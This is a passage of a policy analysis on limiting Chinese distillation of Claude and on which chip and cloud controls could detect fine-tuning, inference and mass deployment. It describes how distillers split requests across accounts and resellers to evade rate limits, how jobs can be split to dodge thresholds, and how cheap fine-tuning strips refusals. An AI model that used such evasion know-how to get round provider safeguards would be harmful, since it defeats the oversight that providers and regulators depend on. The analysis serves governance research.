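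|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Prompts, customer details, origin and usage patterns on its own service | It can't see traffic on other companies' services |
| A cloud company that hosts the model | The same information for its own customers | It may have promised not to share prompts and answers with the developer |
| A service that routes requests among many models | Its own customer's details | It has no duty to share them and earns money from traffic |
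| An unauthorised reseller | Sometimes the customer and the prompts | Its business depends on hiding where requests come from |

Amazon's cloud service guarantees that model providers won't see users' inputs or the models' outputs. Ordinary businesses want that privacy, but it can also benefit a large distillation campaign. A campaign can also look small to each host by dividing its requests among several. Some customers run their own routing software, so no outside company sees all of their requests.

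Resellers are harder still to deal with because most of their customers may have nothing to do with distillation. Many people in China want to use a blocked American model for programming or translation. Their requests make it harder to spot a developer that is collecting training data, and their payments keep the resellers in business. CNAS found one reseller of Claude with more than 50,000 transactions, and another that listed the cost of banned accounts as an ordinary business expense.

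A Chinese developer may not need to contact the American model to get its answers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises reports that some companies bought records of users' conversations from resellers, or passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers. Blocking a reseller's accounts can stop it from collecting new answers, but it can still sell copies of the answers it has saved.

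The parties could find more campaigns by combining what they know, but competitors that share information worry about US antitrust rules, and the Stored Communications Act limits what providers may disclose about their customers. CNAS wants regulators to confirm that companies may exchange technical warning signs without revealing the content of conversations. This would help, but resellers would still replace banned accounts, and some resellers have reappeared under new company names.

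Sanctions have a gap too. When CNAS wrote in June, the Commerce Department did not consider cloud computing, or answering requests to a model, to be covered by export controls. Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List therefore might not have stopped an American company from selling it a model's outputs. The November rule avoids this problem for chips by regulating their delivery to the data centre rather than their rental, but selling text involves no equivalent delivery to regulate.

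Companies can also rent chips through intermediaries. The Business Times cited a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba. But a group of several hundred chips needs a building, a steady power supply and someone to pay for both, so inspectors have more to look for than with a file of saved conversations.

Partial restrictions also send developers to other companies' models. Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models suggests that protection depends heavily on the least protected model that is still good enough to learn from. Chinese companies can also distil one another's open-weight models, including any already trained on Claude's outputs.

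### How much of the delay the restrictions explain

Z.ai's missed November target is the only delay in Reuters' account that had clearly happened. The chip rule can't explain much of it, because the rule took effect on November 19 and gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence. Z.ai might have lost some capacity earlier if its suppliers expected the rule, but nobody has reported that. The stricter safeguards against distillation are a better explanation for this delay.

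Even that rests on one anonymous person, who called the safeguards only part of the cause. An insider may know the schedule but misjudge the reason for a delay. People at a company also have some incentive to blame foreign restrictions instead of their own engineering. The story would also suit American companies, which want more government help against distillation. The report may still be true, and another person independently said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot. Z.ai and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

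The delay could also have ordinary causes. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the model behind GLM-5.4, and larger training runs are more likely to hit technical problems. Z.ai was also bringing a data centre with Chinese chips into use, which could have taken engineers away from other work. AI companies miss release dates without foreign interference, and nobody can know when GLM-5.5 would have been released without the safeguards.

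Moonshot's forecast assumes that the company would lose all its overseas compute, but the rule still allows data centres to serve Chinese customers below the threshold, or above it with a licence. Moonshot may also find other suppliers. If it doesn't, its forecast is plausible. By the rough estimate used earlier, pretraining Kimi K3 would have taken about 3,100 H100s for 90 days. With 750 H100s, the same work would take just over a year.

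How much this would increase the frontier lag depends on how long each open model goes without being replaced. If a new open model started about two months behind the closed ones, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and nothing replaced it until the next major release six months later, the lag would grow to eight months and average five. With 12 months between releases, it would grow to 14 months and average eight. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

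The real increase would probably be smaller. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months after those of Kimi K3, and GLM-5.4 came out while GLM-5.5 was late. Other companies can also publish a better model in the meantime, so people who rely on open weights need only one developer to stay on schedule.

### Distilled answers and the chips to use them

Moonshot reportedly expects its release cycle to double in length without overseas chips, even though, by Anthropic's account, it had already collected millions of answers from Claude. This suggests that distillation cannot replace large amounts of compute, which fits the earlier evidence that a student model must already be well trained before it can learn much from a teacher.

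Training on the answers takes little compute, as with the February campaigns. Under Lambert's assumption, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would contain at most 575 billion tokens, and about 115 H100s could train a model the size of Kimi K3 on them in 90 days. That is well below the rule's threshold of 750, so the rule limits distillation mainly by making it harder to train a good student model in the first place.

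The safeguards work differently, because more chips don't directly replace a better teacher model. At the speed vLLM reports for an efficient service, fewer than 40 Nvidia GB300s running Kimi K3 could generate 575 billion tokens in 90 days. Moonshot could have produced that much text itself, so it evidently wanted Claude's answers for their quality. Without Claude, it would need human experts, or much more compute for repeated attempts and reinforcement learning.

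Each restriction can therefore make the other more effective. A developer that loses access to good answers needs more chips for its own experiments, and one that loses chips benefits more from answers that save it those experiments. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued after the April memorandum that the government should address distillation and chip access together. The reported delays support that view, although it isn't possible to tell from them how much either restriction achieved on its own.

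These measures may make someone using a low-compute route wait longer for the next good open model. They don't restrict access to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public.

Better evidence should come after the February 17 licence deadline. If Moonshot's releases slow down while Z.ai recovers with its Chinese chips, the loss of overseas compute will be the more likely cause. If Z.ai still struggles despite having enough chips, and its models fall behind mainly on skills it previously acquired through distillation, the case that the safeguards worked will be stronger.

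## Whether chip rules can detect or limit fine-tuning and inference

Most chip rules can detect or restrict large numbers of chips, including those used for mass inference, but fine-tuning a model or running a single copy takes so little hardware that it looks like ordinary business. For example, a data centre could stay under the Commerce Department's November threshold of about 750 H100s and still run about 31 copies of Kimi K3 for Chinese companies.

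### Location checks, licences and meters

A location check can reveal that someone has smuggled a chip. In the version closest to use, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Locating chips by GPS or mobile phone masts would require an antenna on each chip, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts those methods two to four years away.

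The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that chip tracking was feasible for the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

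*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If location checks had stopped 99% of them, about 4,500 would still have gotten through. If those were H100s, they would need about 21 months for a 10^26 FLOP training run, but they could run nearly 190 copies of Kimi K3 at once.

Stricter sales bans also leave China some access to chips that can run large models. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress is close to blocking sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government still allows sales of the older H200 to China case by case. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so two eight-chip servers can hold Kimi K3.

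Expiring licences would give governments more control, because a chip would stop or slow down unless an outside authority renewed its licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would also give each licence a budget of FLOP, so that a large training run would need fresh approval. Letting a licence expire could disable a smuggled chip for every purpose, including fine-tuning and inference. But the licence applies to the chip rather than the task, so a criminal could use a properly licensed server like anyone else.

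Slowing an unlicensed chip may not be enough to prevent fine-tuning. One design cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance, but 24 H100s slowed that much could still do the arithmetic for fine-tuning Kimi K2 on 10 million tokens in about five and a half hours.

A usage meter would count the operations a chip performs. An H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying the counts. A trustworthy meter would help check a developer's claims about a large run, but small jobs would be too small a share of the total to stand out. The Kimi K2 fine-tuning job would use 0.06% of what one H100 can do in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on 4 billion tokens would use about 3% of the 90-day total for an eight-chip server.

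Both licences and meters have to withstand tampering. Ansari argues that even a government with a specialised laboratory couldn't open and alter thousands of chips one by one, so it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find. That argument applies to large clusters but not to a single copy of a model, which needs only 8 to 24 chips.

### Limits on links between chips

Limits on the links between chips would make large training clusters impractical. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore suggests that governments could sell chips with these limits to countries they wouldn't trust with ordinary chips.

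Bandwidth limits work because large training runs need constant communication between chips. Each group of chips processes different text, and the groups then combine their updates to the model before the next step. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, each group has to send about 2 TB per step. A 90-day run with 200,000 steps would take a step every 39 seconds. One proposal would restrict chips to less than 1 GB a second outside an approved group. If that limit applied to the group as a whole, sending 2 TB would take at least 33 minutes.

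A small job can stay inside one approved group of chips, so the limit wouldn't slow it. Mass deployment mostly means running many separate copies of a model, each of which can also stay inside its own group. Approved groups smaller than the 64 chips that Moonshot AI recommends would make a service more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

Newer training methods could weaken link limits even for large runs. Ansari describes INTELLECT-1, a model trained on widely separated computers that combined their results only once every 38 minutes. That interval would be just long enough to send the 2 TB. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though nobody knows whether such methods can keep up with frontier training runs.

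### Telling harmful jobs from ordinary ones

Workload classification uses a cluster's power consumption, network traffic and processor activity to identify the kind of job it is running. In one dataset, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the method against users who disguise their work.

Detecting that a server is training a model doesn't reveal the purpose of the training. A company teaching an open model to handle customer complaints and a criminal training it to stop refusing requests can use the same software on the same server for the same number of hours. Only the training examples differ, and measurements of power or traffic don't show them.

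Controls inside the chip could examine the job more closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) favours them for this reason, but also describes severe, unsolved problems in securing the hardware. A chip might, for instance, certify a digital fingerprint of the training data. An inspector could compare it with the fingerprints of known harmful datasets, but editing a single word of a dataset would give it a different fingerprint.

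Cloud providers can also check who their customers are and what they want the chips for. Under one proposal Ansari describes, a provider would count each customer's chip-hours, without looking at code or data, and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. Customers could avoid the warning by splitting a job. A RAND analysis found that someone could, in theory, have hidden the training of BLOOM as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP, each using about three H100s for 90 days.

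Someone removing refusals wouldn't have to split the job. At the price used earlier, $500 rents about 350 H100-hours. A threshold low enough to cover that would apply to anyone who rented one eight-chip server for two days, and it would still miss people who own their chips.

### Why mass inference is easier to detect

At the power draw that Sastry and colleagues use, the H100s for the national service described earlier would need about 45 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the H100s for a million agents would need nearly 900 megawatts. Newer chips would need somewhat less. At the rental price used earlier, renting the H100s would cost about $1.2 million a day for the national service and $25 million a day for the million agents. Electricity companies already meter their customers' power, and infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre.

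One copy of Kimi K3 running on 24 H100s would draw about 30 kilowatts, and even BLOOM's training run averaged only 150 kilowatts. Power readings also can't distinguish AI from other computing, such as climate simulation, without other evidence, and Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would raise false alarms.

Large operators are harder to notice if they spread inference over many sites. The 720 H100s needed for a thousand agents, for example, could be split into groups of only 36 at 20 sites. Purchase and rental records could still reveal the total if someone combined the records of different companies. This would not help if thousands of unconnected people each ran their own copy, because there would be no large operator to find.

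The table sums up which uses each mechanism could detect or limit.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Small fine-tuning or distillation job | One running copy | Mass deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Near-term | Only on smuggled chips | Only on smuggled chips | Only on smuggled chips |
| Expiring licences | Requires R&D | Only by disabling the chips | Only by disabling the chips | Yes |
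| Usage meters | Requires R&D | Too small to stand out | Too small to stand out | Yes |
| Link limits in the chip | Speculative | No | No | May raise costs |
| Workload classification | Deployable in cooperative clouds | Detects training, not its purpose | Detects inference, not its purpose | Yes |
| Cloud customer checks | Near-term | Rented chips only | Rented chips only | Yes, on rented chips |
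| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | No | No | Yes |

### Two reviews of what is ready

The ratings come from the first of two reviews that Ansari published in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April, covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of chips. *Beyond Training*, from September, covers 20 controls on inference. In both, Ansari uses a four-point scale and takes the more cautious view when sources disagree about a mechanism's readiness.

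| Rating | Examples from the hardware review | Results of the inference review |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, inspections, export controls | 15 controls, including token counts, output filters, rate limits and account suspension |
| Near-term | Location checks by software, chip registries | 2: logs of which experts a model uses, and proof that it ran in a protected part of the hardware |
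| Requires R&D | Usage meters, off-switches, proof of how a developer trained a model | 2: mathematical proofs and hardware certificates for individual outputs |
| Speculative | Link limits in the chip, joint government approval of training runs | 1: energy monitoring for each request |

The hardware review finds that the controls an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters and off-switches also depend on a few countries making nearly all advanced chips, which lets those countries insist on such features. Ansari estimates that this advantage could fade between about 2032 and 2036, around the time the features might become widespread.

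The inference review looks more encouraging, but it uses a weaker definition of "deployable". A control qualifies if a major provider already uses the underlying technology, even if only for billing. The evidence comes from the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 controls, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously.

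Ansari also rated the controls against 12 kinds of opponent, defined by three levels of resources and four roles (developer, operator, user and fine-tuner). Thirteen controls were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with a state's resources. None was adequate against a state that runs the model on its own hardware. A provider's separate filters and account bans may still work after fine-tuning, unlike a model's own refusals.

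Even on a provider's own service, an available control may not be effective. Distillers can weaken rate limits by spreading requests across many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which would take under 14 minutes at the 50 requests a minute that Anthropic's lowest tier allowed in May. Rate limits therefore depend on reliable identity checks. Another control, showing the model's reasoning, can help an auditor notice misuse but also helps distillers.

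Both reviews offer few ways to detect or limit the use of a downloaded model on a private server. Ansari's September paper leaves this case to hardware controls because no provider is involved. But the April paper says most hardware mechanisms are for training, and mechanisms for inference are "almost entirely absent" from the literature.

### The case for and against wider monitoring

Monitoring is easiest to extend to cloud providers, because they could use their billing records to report their largest inference customers with little extra work. Governments could then learn about mass deployments. Many countries have no frontier developers to regulate, and Ansari argues that inference is therefore the only stage at which they have much influence.

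Changes to the chips need not take up much silicon. One off-switch design would put 10,000 small security circuits on each chip. At about 40,000 transistors apiece, they would use half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Delay is a bigger problem, because chips without such circuits would remain in use for years.

Monitoring what people ask a model is much more intrusive than counting chips. Ansari compares it to communications surveillance and says it is unresolved whether privacy laws would allow enough of it to be effective. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring records for 30 days but lets approved customers opt out. A compulsory system might remove that option. An oppressive government could use such records against its critics. Remote off-switches would also give chip-making countries power over everyone who buys their chips.

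False alarms would put much of the burden on harmless users. Suppose 80 of the roughly 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face were dangerous, and a test correctly classified 95% of both dangerous and harmless versions. It would catch 76 dangerous versions and wrongly flag about 4,000 harmless ones. Anyone determined to avoid the test could still do so by buying a server.

Caputo says that rules based on pretraining could be fairly light because they applied to a few rich companies and not to users. In a more crowded industry, he expects a greater risk that rules will be ineffective or overbearing. Monitoring every small job would probably be both ineffective and overbearing. Requiring cloud companies to report customers who use thousands of chips is easier to defend, since it affects few people and concerns the uses that chip records can reveal.

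### Alternatives that don't depend on chips

Protecting the weights of closed models prevents outsiders from fine-tuning them or running them without supervision. It does not restrict the use of weights that a developer publishes, nor does it prevent distillation, which trains another model on outputs available through an ordinary account.

Tests before an open release are the last that can be run while the developer can still keep the weights private. They have to reflect what an attacker could do, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, and allow plenty of inference. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. But the British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released had no authority to stop a Chinese company from publishing them, and a single developer that ignores a bad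 result can make a dangerous model public.

Screening purchases of materials that could be used to cause harm works regardless of which AI model the buyer used. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. DNA screening affects far fewer people than monitoring AI use would. It works well only if nearly all suppliers take part, and a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble any known one is harder to recognise. It also covers only one step towards one kind of weapon, and hackers don't have to buy anything comparable to carry out a cyberattack.

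For cyberattacks, the nearest equivalent is to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. A fix works against human hackers as well as every AI model. Faster updates would help against attacks like the ones GLM-5.3 built against Firefox, whatever hardware the attacker had. The work never ends, though, and some equipment never gets updates. Defenders also need a lot of inference, because they have to search all their software for flaws, while an attacker may need to find only one. A general limit on mass inference could therefore hurt defenders more than attackers, unless defenders were exempt.
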